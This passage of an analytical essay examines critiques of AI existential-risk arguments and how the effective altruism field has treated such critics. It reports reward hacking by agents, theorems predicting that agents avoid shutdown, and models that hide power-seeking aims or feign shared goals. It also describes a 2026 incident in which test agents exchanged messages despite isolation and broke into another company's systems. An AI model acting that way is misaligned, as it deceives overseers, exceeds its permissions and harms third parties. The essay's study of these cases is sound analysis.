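Carlsmith's argument needs something like the last claim, but the evidence offered is mostly for the first. Most people pursue money, at least by working, but like Thorstad, they would not rob a bank for it. Almost nobody tries to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the idea unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

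The informal argument for the last claim is that companies will deploy misaligned systems, which will seek power at our expense. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. Catastrophe requires a system that hardly minds disempowering humanity, or one that values something else so much that it would accept the loss of humanity to get it.

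The known failures of training are much milder. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head so it couldn't see them. Another agent had learned to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks such mistakes become rarer as systems become more capable and learn from more varied situations. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

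That test is weak evidence for Thorstad's conclusion. It shows that the model understands what people want, and many early arguments about AI risk relied on the assumption that this would be difficult. But a model can understand what people want without acting on it, just as a fraudster can explain why fraud is wrong. Thorstad himself mentions that a system hoping to disempower humanity would have reason to hide that aim.

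Thorstad may also demand more than Carlsmith's argument needs. Thorstad's version of the claim is about a wide range of agents, whereas Carlsmith's fourth step requires only that some misaligned systems seek power. If companies run millions of copies of many systems, even a rare power-seeking kind could matter. But it would have to defeat people and all the better-behaved systems, so the argument would depend more on Carlsmith's fifth step.

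### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Because the informal argument has persuaded few sceptics, some researchers have looked for a mathematical proof. The best known is by Alexander Turner and colleagues, from 2021. In their model, an agent moves between states of the world and collects a reward in each. Its power in a given state is roughly how much reward it could expect to collect from there, given uncertainty about which states bring rewards. States that lead to many others tend to give the agent more power, and shutdown leads to no others.

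Turner and colleagues then ask which choices are best under *most* assignments of rewards to states. They take any assignment, shuffle the rewards among the states and count how often each choice is best. Suppose, to simplify, that a patient agent must settle permanently in one of ten states, one of which is shutdown. The highest reward lands on shutdown in one shuffle out of ten, so in the other nine the agent does better by avoiding it. The theorems are much more general, but the conclusion is similar. For most reward functions, an agent does better by keeping its options open, and so usually by avoiding shutdown.

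Thorstad accepts the mathematics but makes three objections to what people infer from it. One is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would also accumulate resources at everyone else's expense, but don't prove it. Keeping options open could even be a reason to spare people. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow points out that an agent which disempowered humans would have fewer agents left to interact with.

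He also thinks that if the theorems described real systems, a simple trick would remove the danger. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep, and which it can never leave. In the simplified example, ninety dream states would sit beside the nine ordinary ones, and the highest reward would fall in Dreamland in 90 of 99 cases, or about 91%. By the same reasoning, most agents would go there. If that would work, it is an easy way to make AI safe. But if it would fail because a clever agent would see that all the dream states are equivalent, then we can't predict how a clever agent behaves by counting shuffles.

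Finally, agents do not get their values by shuffling. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Each further crime against her that we added to his options would increase the share of possible shuffles that favour crime, but it would not make him more likely to commit one. His values came from his upbringing, and he could not easily have ended up with values that swap helping and robbing.

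This is a good objection to the theorems, which contain no model of training. It is less reassuring about AI, because the two sides disagree about whether training instils values as reliably as a decent upbringing. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish catastrophic power-seeking, but its probability could still be substantial. If his criticisms persuaded someone to cut the probability of Carlsmith's fourth step from 65% to 6.5%, the total would drop from about 5% to about 0.5%, which is still above the 0.31% at which AI safety matches bednets for people now alive.

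Until recently, philosophers had done little of this kind of testing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that critics mostly made their case in newspapers, interviews and social media, and that hardly any had developed it rigorously in academic journals. Estimates made before 2025 had therefore faced less expert criticism than their prominence might suggest.

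### Doubts about rapid self-improvement

In the standard argument, as Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, a sufficiently capable AI improves its own design, the improved version does so faster, and the system is soon far beyond human control. People would have little time to notice and correct a mistake. The strong form of this idea is the *singularity hypothesis*, which Thorstad has argued against in a published paper.

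In the Into AI Safety interview, Thorstad objects that there is little data behind the very strong claim that AI's growth will keep speeding up until it is many times more intelligent than any person. Suppose an AI's ability doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, and so on. These periods add up to no more than twenty-four months, so on paper its ability passes every limit within two years. If each doubling takes twelve months, the system makes ten doublings in ten years and people have time to respond. Thorstad says that defenders often retreat to the weaker claim that AI will keep improving until it matches humans, which he regards as an entirely different hypothesis.

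He was speaking in October 2025, and the evidence since then is mixed. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. That is an acceleration, but a single change of pace doesn't show that doubling times keep getting shorter. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index, also found faster progress after April 2024. But its September 2026 data insight puts the index's rise since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, and the best models of 2026 have stayed close to that trend.

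Meanwhile, AI systems now do much more of the work of building AI. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post that Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, so the figures are uncertain. If they are roughly right, the process that is supposed to cause an intelligence explosion has begun, but the index does not yet show one. That fits Thorstad's doubts, because research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and extra effort may only keep progress steady. But six months is a short test, and any effect would appear mainly in models that companies have not released yet.

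AI could be dangerous without an intelligence explosion. Steady progress at the present rate might produce systems that outperform people at most tasks within some years. Thorstad recognises that many people now worry about AI for reasons unrelated to the singularity.

### What the 2026 incidents bear on

Thorstad's paper came out a month before the July hacking incident, in which agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and METR published reports on the incident in August. METR found that hundreds of agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged messages and joined the attack, apparently mainly to understand how their test was scored.

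The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can pursue what is useful to them without being told to. These agents went after access to another company's computers, the equivalent of robbing the bank in Thorstad's example. The incident also undercuts his remark that many examples of goals going wrong involve very simple systems, because these were among the most capable models in the world. It shows that asking a model about its intentions is a poor test of what it will do during a long task, since models of this kind can explain why breaking into a company is wrong.

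The incident is much weaker evidence about catastrophe than about rule-breaking. The agents had a small, local goal. Their task was hacking, so it is not surprising that their unauthorised behaviour was more hacking. METR's account of the motive doesn't suggest that they wanted lasting power over people, and OpenAI contained them once it understood what had happened. The incident should change the mind of anyone who doubted that AI systems would ever break rules to reach a goal, but it gives less reason for change to people who already accepted that and doubted only that any system would go on to disempower humanity.

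The incident bears on Carlsmith's fifth step in one way. The critic of *The Precipice* imagined a single AI that would struggle to win followers. Hundreds of agents cooperating without permission look more like the scenario the critic's opponent had in mind, although cooperating in one attack is far easier than running the world.

### How far the estimate must fall

How much an exaggeration matters depends on which argument for prioritizing AI safety one accepts. The table shows the lowest extinction risk at which each argument still holds. It assumes that spending $1 billion removes 1% of the risk and spending $10 billion removes 10%, that delaying AI by a year removes 5%, and that AI could otherwise have prevented every death during that year.

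| Version of the argument | Lowest risk at which it works |
|---|---|
| Delay AI by a year, counting only people now alive | 16% |
| Fund AI safety before bednets, counting only people now alive | 0.31% |
| Spend $10 billion of US public money on AI safety, for Americans' benefit | 0.015% per decade |
| Fund AI safety before bednets, with 10¹⁴ future people | 1 in 4 million |
| The same, with 10¹⁸ future people | 1 in 40 billion |
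| The same, with 10²⁴ future people | 1 in 40 quadrillion |

The median leader's 25% in the 2026 survey is high enough for every row, and Ord's 10% is high enough for every row except the delay. The superforecasters' 0.38% barely justifies choosing AI safety over bednets for the sake of people now alive, so if it is even modestly exaggerated, that choice is no longer justified. The forum critic's 0.05% is too low for that argument and, spread over ten decades, for the government's. It is still 2,000 times the risk required by the argument that counts 10¹⁴ future people.

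Someone who ignores small probabilities would reject the case for spending on AI safety at a different level of risk. Greaves and MacAskill's one-in-100,000 chance that $1 billion averts a catastrophe is just above Condorcet's threshold, so if the risk is a third lower than they suppose, someone using that threshold would ignore the whole programme. For someone using Monton's threshold of one in two quadrillion, the risk would have to be 20 billion times lower to have the same effect.

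In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, from December 2025, Thorstad describes his strategy against the longtermist version as "shedding zeroes". He expects no single objection to defeat it, but each of several removes a few powers of ten. With 10¹⁴ future people, AI safety starts out 4,000 times as good as bednets. If the risk is a tenth of what Greaves and MacAskill think, the money achieves a tenth as much, and the long, safe future has only a 1% chance of being possible, AI safety becomes less than half as good as bednets. With 10²⁴ people, AI safety is still four billion times as good after the same three objections.

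Thorstad wrote that post partly in reply to Richard Chappell, who had argued that even a 1% chance of enormous stakes makes the stakes enormous in expectation. Thorstad objects that 1% is a lot to grant without evidence. Anyone can invent a story about the far future, such as one in which everybody has to listen to Christmas carols forever, and nearly all such stories must have tiny probabilities because they can't all be true. Chappell answered in the comments that he had only been explaining how expected value works. Thorstad's earlier paper had called the arguments for a time of perils "inconclusive", and Chappell is right that this isn't enough to rule it out. A critic who wants to reduce the expected value by orders of magnitude has to argue that the probabilities are low, not just that nobody has shown they are high.

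The zeroes are also not independent of one another. In the interview, Thorstad said he thinks the risk is lower than many longtermists believe. If the risk is lower, removing a given fraction of it improves our chance of surviving this century by less. But a low risk in every century also means a longer expected future, which makes surviving this century worth more. In his constant-risk model, these two effects cancel exactly. For a donor who accepts that model, whether Ord exaggerated the total risk matters less than how much of it comes from AI and whether $1 billion would remove 1% of the AI risk.

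## How critics of these premises have been received in the field

Many critics of the case for AI safety are insiders, and several worked at institutes that the field's funders supported. That counts against the charge that nobody examines the premises. But people in the field can host critics, and even pay them, while ignoring what they write. Four questions help to tell whether they took a criticism seriously: whether anyone published or hosted it, whether anyone paid for it, whether a senior person answered its substance, and whether any position or budget changed afterwards.

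How critics have been received depends partly on what they attack. Some dispute the probability of catastrophe, the value of the future or the rule of maximising expected value. Others ask who gets to decide such things for everyone, and they have been received worst.

### "Democratising Risk"

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argued that the methods of existential risk research were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase the danger. Carla Zoe Cremer was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Luke Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They focused on what they called the *techno-utopian approach*, which draws on utilitarianism and longtermism. Existential risk is usually defined to include the permanent loss of humanity's potential, which requires a judgment about what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp pointed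 out that people who value virtue, freedom or equality need not regard a future without industry as a disaster. They argued that the field's founders had built their own idea of a good future, which most people don't share, into the definition of the risk. They wanted a more diverse field and more democratic policymaking.

*Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (Cremer, 2021), released with the paper, describes how hard it was for Cremer and Kemp to publish their work. Cremer reports that the text went through 28 versions and more than twenty reviewers, about half of whom the pair had picked because they were likely to be sceptical. Some reviewers said that the field already welcomed criticism and that there was no techno-utopian approach, then tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Senior scholars told the pair in private that people who criticised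 central figures might lose their grants from Open Philanthropy and similar sources. Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether that fear was justified. They lost friends, collaborators and mentors in the dispute.

Several funders replied under the post. MacAskill said it pained him to hear that people had discouraged the authors, and offered to find money for "red team" work, in which people look for flaws in effective altruism, longtermism or the conclusions drawn from them. A grantmaker whom other readers addressed as Nick promised that such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutions. Another commenter wrote that whoever had predicted trouble from funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, also wanted to pay for critiques.

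Outsiders can't easily check these promises without knowing which critics later applied for funding and whether they received it. But the promises suggest that the senior scholars feared a reaction the funders did not intend. That fear would still be a problem, because scholars who expect to lose a grant may keep quiet even if they are wrong.

The funders mostly wrote about how people had treated the authors. One of the most popular replies about the paper itself came from a reader called Rubi, who thought it was poorly argued because it tried to cover too much. Rubi said it questioned *differential technological development*, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, without setting out the case for it, and didn't mention how hard it would be to give future generations a say in a democracy. Cremer answered that the paper was meant to list open questions,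 not settle them. She said an earlier reviewer had called it polemical and had told them to focus on one part and also to compare the approach with its alternatives. She also complained that nobody asks supporters of the approach to answer every possible objection. Rubi replied that answering *any* of the obvious objections would have been enough.

The objection about breadth seems fair, and some sympathetic readers shared it, but it justifies asking for revisions rather than blocking publication. Cremer and Kemp also had a point about uneven standards when they noted that differential technological development had won wide acceptance with almost no peer-reviewed research behind it. Bostrom's 2013 paper contains an arithmetic error of a factor of ten billion, and Greaves and MacAskill cite nothing for their claim that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk from AI. Neither weakness did much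 to slow the spread of the ideas.

The paper eventually came out as a 50-page chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk* in 2024. Cremer and Kemp kept the charge that the field defines existential risk in terms of a belief system most people don't hold. Their forum post had also asked for structural changes, including the break-up of large funders, protection for whistleblowers and a wider say over grants. One otherwise sympathetic reader asked who could break up a private foundation. Cremer repeated the criticism in her 2023 essay *How effective altruists ignored risk*, where she described the study of existential risk as a field "funded, populated, and driven by EAs" and said that disagreeing with its core assumptions had become exhausting.

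### What the prizes rewarded

In March 2022, three months after the dispute, the organisers of the EA Forum began planning a contest with cash prizes for criticism of effective altruism. The evidence connecting the contest to the dispute is only circumstantial. *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming* (2022) cites an essay by Joshua Teperowski Monrad that appeared twelve days after Cremer's post and linked to it. *Announcing a contest* (2022) promised $100,000 in prizes. The organisers received 341 entries and awarded $120,000 to 31 of them.

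Open Philanthropy ran its own contest in 2023, with more money and a narrower subject. The table groups the prize money from both contests by the premise each winning entry mainly discusses.

| Subject of the winning essay | 2022 contest | 2023 contest |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe, including when advanced AI will arrive | $25,000 | $225,000 |
| Value of the future | $23,000 | not eligible |
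| Decision rule | $1,000 | not eligible |
| Who decides, and how money shapes decisions | $1,000 | not eligible |
| Other subjects | $70,000 | not eligible |

The largest prize in the 2022 contest went to Alex Bates for work on the charity evaluator GiveWell. Jennifer Lin and Lukas Gloor each won $20,000, Lin for a review of Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when transformative AI will arrive and Gloor for an account of population ethics. Gloor separates the duties everyone has from goals people may choose for themselves, such as creating a large and happy future. Pettigrew's argument that a cautious longtermist might prefer extinction won $1,000. Essays by Tyler Alterman and Michael Nielsen, which won $5,000 each, could also count as criticism of the decision rule, because they describe the misery of trying to maximise the good in every part of one's life.

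The judges gave no single judge a veto, so that fundamental criticism could get through. They reasoned that a challenge to the movement's foundations can be controversial and still very important. One judge suspected that essays attacking the foundations tended to make fewer clear recommendations, since doing both takes a lot of work. That would explain some of the pattern without any hostility to critics.

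Essays criticizing the movement's money and power did worst. An entry on demographics and power in the movement won nothing, though one judge, who described their views as left-leaning and non-consequentialist, thought it deserved at least $5,000. Another unsuccessful essay, which a second judge listed among the near misses, argued that the movement depended too heavily on ultra-rich donors such as Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and did not acknowledge the conflicts of interest. FTX collapsed that November. The weakness the essay described turned out to be serious, though the essay had not predicted a fraud.

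Criticism of GiveWell changed a budget more clearly than criticism of AI risk did. One prize-winning essay argued that GiveWell should assume the benefits of deworming fade over time. GiveWell agreed that allowing for more fading would make deworming look less cost-effective, and said an earlier correction would have redirected between $2 million and $8 million. GiveWell's published model contained an assumption about how the benefits last that affected its grants, but a critic of longtermism has no equivalent number to change. Open Philanthropy divides its money between worldviews, and even a philosopher who refuted one of them could not calculate how much money should move.

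### Paying for sceptics about the probability

The 2023 contest admitted only essays about probabilities, so an essay that accepted every probability but argued that future people don't count could not have won. Open Philanthropy (2023) asked how likely it was that someone would develop AGI by 2043, and how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control would be if AGI arrived by 2070. Two thirds of each score depended on how far the essay changed a judge's beliefs about these questions, and one third on how well it clarified the concepts.

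Open Philanthropy has awarded money to critics of its views on AI risk. According to Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the six winners out of 135 entries were more sceptical of AI risk than the foundation, as one would expect when it was looking for the best challenges. The winning entries included Freitas-Groff's comparisons with other disasters and an argument that financial markets don't expect transformative AI soon. Open Philanthropy gave a further $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for the tournament in which superforecasters put the risk far lower than AI experts did. Schukraft called it "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". The foundation had already recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute over three years.

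Some of the loudest complaints came from people who thought the critics had been treated too generously. Zvi Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal of the essay about financial markets and did not understand why it had won. He also thought the effort put into the contest would probably be wasted, because the judges had not said which arguments they accepted. Zach Stein-Perlman, a reader, considered the winning essays he knew methodologically hopeless or very weak as evidence, and worried that other people would defer to them because of the prize. Ted Sanders, who had entered the contest himself, defended the markets essay, arguing that investors have strong reasons to get such things right.

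Schukraft told a reader not to assume that the entries had moved the judges' views "a ton". The judges may have already made up their minds, or they may have started from estimates so high that a good sceptical essay could lower them without changing any grants. The lowest estimates on the panel were 10% for AGI by 2043 and 5% for catastrophe if AGI comes by 2070. Multiplying them gives a risk of at least 0.5%. If such a catastrophe killed everyone, that risk would exceed the 0.31% at which, on Greaves and MacAskill's guess, AI safety matches bednets for people now alive. A judge who gave 25% for each would start at about 6%, and an essay would have to cut that figure twentyfold to reverse the comparison.

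A contest about probability was a sensible way to test the case for spending on AI, because if the probability estimates hold up, the funder doesn't need strong longtermism to justify its grants. But the contest could not show whether the funder would pay for, or listen to, an equally strong attack on its moral premises.

### Thorstad at Oxford

Thorstad has had the fullest hearing of any critic of claims about the value of the future. The Global Priorities Institute, which Greaves directed until 2022, was founded in 2018 to study questions that matter to people trying to do the most good. The institute's *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022* records that Thorstad joined as a postdoctoral researcher in autumn 2020. Open Philanthropy supported the institute, so a funder of AI safety also helped to employ one of its most persistent critics.

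His work appears throughout the institute's list of publications, alongside Greaves and MacAskill's. The list includes his two papers on the mathematics of existential risk, his criticism of the singularity hypothesis and an early paper on power-seeking theorems. Tarsney, who was on the institute's staff, and outside authors such as Russell, Kosonen and Pettigrew also have work on the decision rule in the list.

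Effective altruists have read him too. The EA Forum's page on the Global Priorities Institute lists a summary of his paper on mistaken calculations with 63 points and 23 comments. The institute's own link to Beckstead and Thomas's paper on a paradox about tiny probabilities got five points and one comment. A link to a technical paper usually attracts fewer readers than a plain summary, but the gap fits the impression that forum readers argue more about the value of the future than about the decision rule.

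Thorstad has also drawn detailed replies. Ord, who built the model that Thorstad started from, defended his side at length on the forum, and Bentham's Bulldog wrote a long rebuttal. The 2022 contest gave Thorstad's essay on the time of perils a $1,000 prize. The judges thought he said too little about whether his assumptions were reasonable, and they gave another $1,000 to the top commenter for supplying that discussion.

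Ord responded to Thorstad's criticism, though his position changed little. He accepted that Thorstad's point about background risk would matter if that risk stayed high, but they still disagree about whether it will. Thorstad's work is harder to dismiss as weak than Cremer and Kemp's because it appeared in *Ethics* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, two of the leading journals in moral philosophy. Peer reviewers can check whether an argument follows from its assumptions, but they can't settle how high the risk will be centuries from now.

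The institute closed at the end of July 2025. Its farewell page gives no reason, but says that a community of researchers will continue working on many of its questions. People sometimes confuse it with the Future of Humanity Institute, where Cremer worked, which Oxford closed on 16 April 2024. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that the Faculty of Philosophy had told that institute to stop hiring and raising funds, and had decided not to renew its remaining staff's contracts. The faculty has not made its reasons public.

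There is no evidence in either record that anyone closed an institute to get rid of critics, and both closures also left prominent longtermists without an academic base. The closures may still hurt critics more, because supporters of the case for AI safety can look for work at think tanks or AI companies, whereas jobs that allow years of testing its philosophical premises are mostly in universities. Thorstad had moved to Vanderbilt University by 2023, and he continues to publish without the institute.

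### Bostrom and the alleged taboo

A LessWrong commenter predicted that readers would dislike Bostrom's 2026 paper on the best time to launch a superintelligence because it "violates a major taboo in the community". The supposed taboo was admitting that a pause in AI development might deny billions of living people the medicine that would have saved them. The commenter praised Bostrom for choosing careful analysis over socially acceptable views.

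Readers who argued with the paper mostly argued about its content. One thought that Bostrom had confused the interests of people alive today with those of an old person who has no younger relatives to worry about. The commenter accused this reader of ignoring most of the paper, which discusses both the old and the possibility of better medicine without superintelligence. The reader then made a sharper objection, that Bostrom never estimates how likely such medicine is, although he says it could push the best launch date back considerably and models the pace of safety research in great detail. Bostrom himself appears to have replied, pointing to some further remarks on the question and apologising for having "nothing numerical" to add.

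Others debated whether a pause would harm people or merely fail to help them. One commenter compared regulators to a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure, whom no patient could sue, rather than to a factory whose fumes cause cancer. Another thought a better comparison was someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head. A third pointed out that fast AI development might also hurt living people, through mass unemployment or the concentration of power.

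People discuss the subject at such length that it is not much of a taboo. But it would be a mistake to generalise from Bostrom's case, because he founded much of the field. A graduate student with the same argument might have had a colder reception, or expected one and written about something else. Barnett makes a stronger case for speeding up AI than Bostrom does, and many people on the EA Forum have been willing to argue with him too.

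The discussion also contains some evidence, all from personal experience, about how much the community relies on the premise. The first commenter said that many people had told them that faster AI would be unjustified even if the risk were low, because of the huge number of potential future people. If that is accurate, some members of the community do rely on the long future in ordinary arguments about AI policy. The reader who disagreed described LessWrong as a place where many people are frightened for their own lives and their children's, and where future generations matter more in calculations than in anyone's feelings.

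### Criticism that rejects the framework

Some critics do not want to improve the case for AI safety. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who once wrote as a longtermist, argue that longtermism and effective altruism belong to a family of ideologies with roots in eugenics. They think these ideologies drive both the race to build AGI and the fear of it, and they would prefer that people build limited systems for specific purposes. This argument did not suit either contest, since the 2023 rules excluded it and critics who want the movement to disappear have little reason to enter a competition meant to improve it.

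Zvi Mowshowitz made a related complaint from much closer to the movement. In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, he welcomed anyone paying for public criticism, but asked readers to notice which kinds the organisers said in their 2022 announcement they would and would not reward. He listed 21 assumptions that he thought the organisers had made without stating them. The judges gave him $1,000, although many disagreed with his claims, and noted that they all had a conflict of interest because he was criticising their contest.

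Nielsen's prize-winning essay uses the term "EA judo" for the way effective altruism can absorb criticism without being threatened by it. A critic shows that some project does harm, and an effective altruist replies that this is a reason to choose projects more carefully, which is the aim of effective altruism. The reply is often correct. If malaria nets turned out to do more harm than good, an effective altruist should stop buying them. The reply works much less well against Cremer and Kemp, who object to a small group with its own idea of the good choosing for everyone. Their objection would still apply if the same group made better calculations.

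One of the 2022 judges said that the contest lacked ideological criticism most of all, and that they would have liked better-informed criticism from the left. The judge thought most left-wing critiques were out of date or too uncharitable to be useful, and repeated Nielsen's suggestion of a second panel made up of people strongly opposed to the movement. This would have been a cheap way to test the results. Agreement between two such different panels on any essay would have been good evidence that the essay was strong, and a complete lack of agreement would have shown how far the results depended on who was judging.

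### Critics who leave no record

These cases are all well known because someone published. Cremer and Kemp said that many effective altruists had thanked them privately for "standing in the firing line" and would not have dared to do the same. Some agreed with the paper but asked not to be named. A reader who defended the pair anonymously said that open disagreement would probably end any chance of being hired or funded by an effective altruist organisation.

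That argument is hard to test. Defenders of the movement reasonably ask for examples of criticism that fear has suppressed, and critics reasonably answer that suppressed criticism doesn't produce examples. Suspicion also spread easily in the same discussion. The anonymous reader wondered why Rubi, who defended the established view, would need a pseudonym, and mentioned Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had reviewed a draft of the paper. Ó hÉigeartaigh denied being Rubi and asked the moderators to check. Rubi turned out to be using a nickname, and the moderators warned the anonymous reader about insulting other people.

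Some critics prefer to raise their objections privately. The 2022 contest accepted confidential entries, and one of its prizes went to a critique that Nuño Sempere had sent directly to the organisation concerned. The judges encouraged him to publish it if the organisation had not dealt with the critique's main claims within a year. Confidentiality protects critics who fear the consequences of publishing, but it keeps their criticism out of any public record of how the field responds.

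Funders could provide better evidence by publishing how often they support applicants who have criticised their worldview in print, compared with similar applicants who have not. The comparison would be rough, since critics' proposals may also differ in quality and some critics would never apply, but it would still help test the promises funders made in 2021.

### What alignment researchers argue about

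Almost all of the debate over these premises has taken place among effective altruists, philosophers and funders. Technical alignment researchers argue constantly, but usually about other premises. Quintin Pope's winning essay in the 2023 contest disputes the use of human evolution as evidence that an AI's abilities could suddenly outgrow its good behaviour. In another winning essay, David Wheaton puts the chance that a system will pretend to share its trainers' goals at less than 1% by default. Both essays also appeared on LessWrong, where many alignment researchers read and write. They concern the probability of catastrophe, and readers can follow them without knowing what longtermism is.

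In technical work, expected-value maximization appears mostly as a hypothesis about how machines will behave. One common argument is that advanced AI systems will maximize expected value because other agents could exploit them if they didn't. The philosopher Adam Bales rejected that argument in work at the Global Priorities Institute. Thornley, who also worked there, has proposed training agents to have no preference between being switched off sooner and later, so that they will do useful work without resisting shutdown. An engineer could test this on a small agent, and the result would not depend on how many people she expects to live in the future.

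Most alignment researchers can do their daily work without examining the moral premises, just as structural engineers don't need a theory of why bridge collapses are bad. The premises matter more when researchers choose between projects. Someone who gives moral weight only to people now alive has more reason to study how AI might kill everyone in the next ten years than how it might lock in bad values for a million years.

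These premises matter most in the debate about slowing down. The July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies doesn't specify how long a slowdown might be worthwhile. In Bostrom's model, the worthwhile delay is far longer for someone who cares only about humanity's survival than for someone who counts only people now alive. The signatories could therefore agree on every technical question and still disagree about how long to wait.
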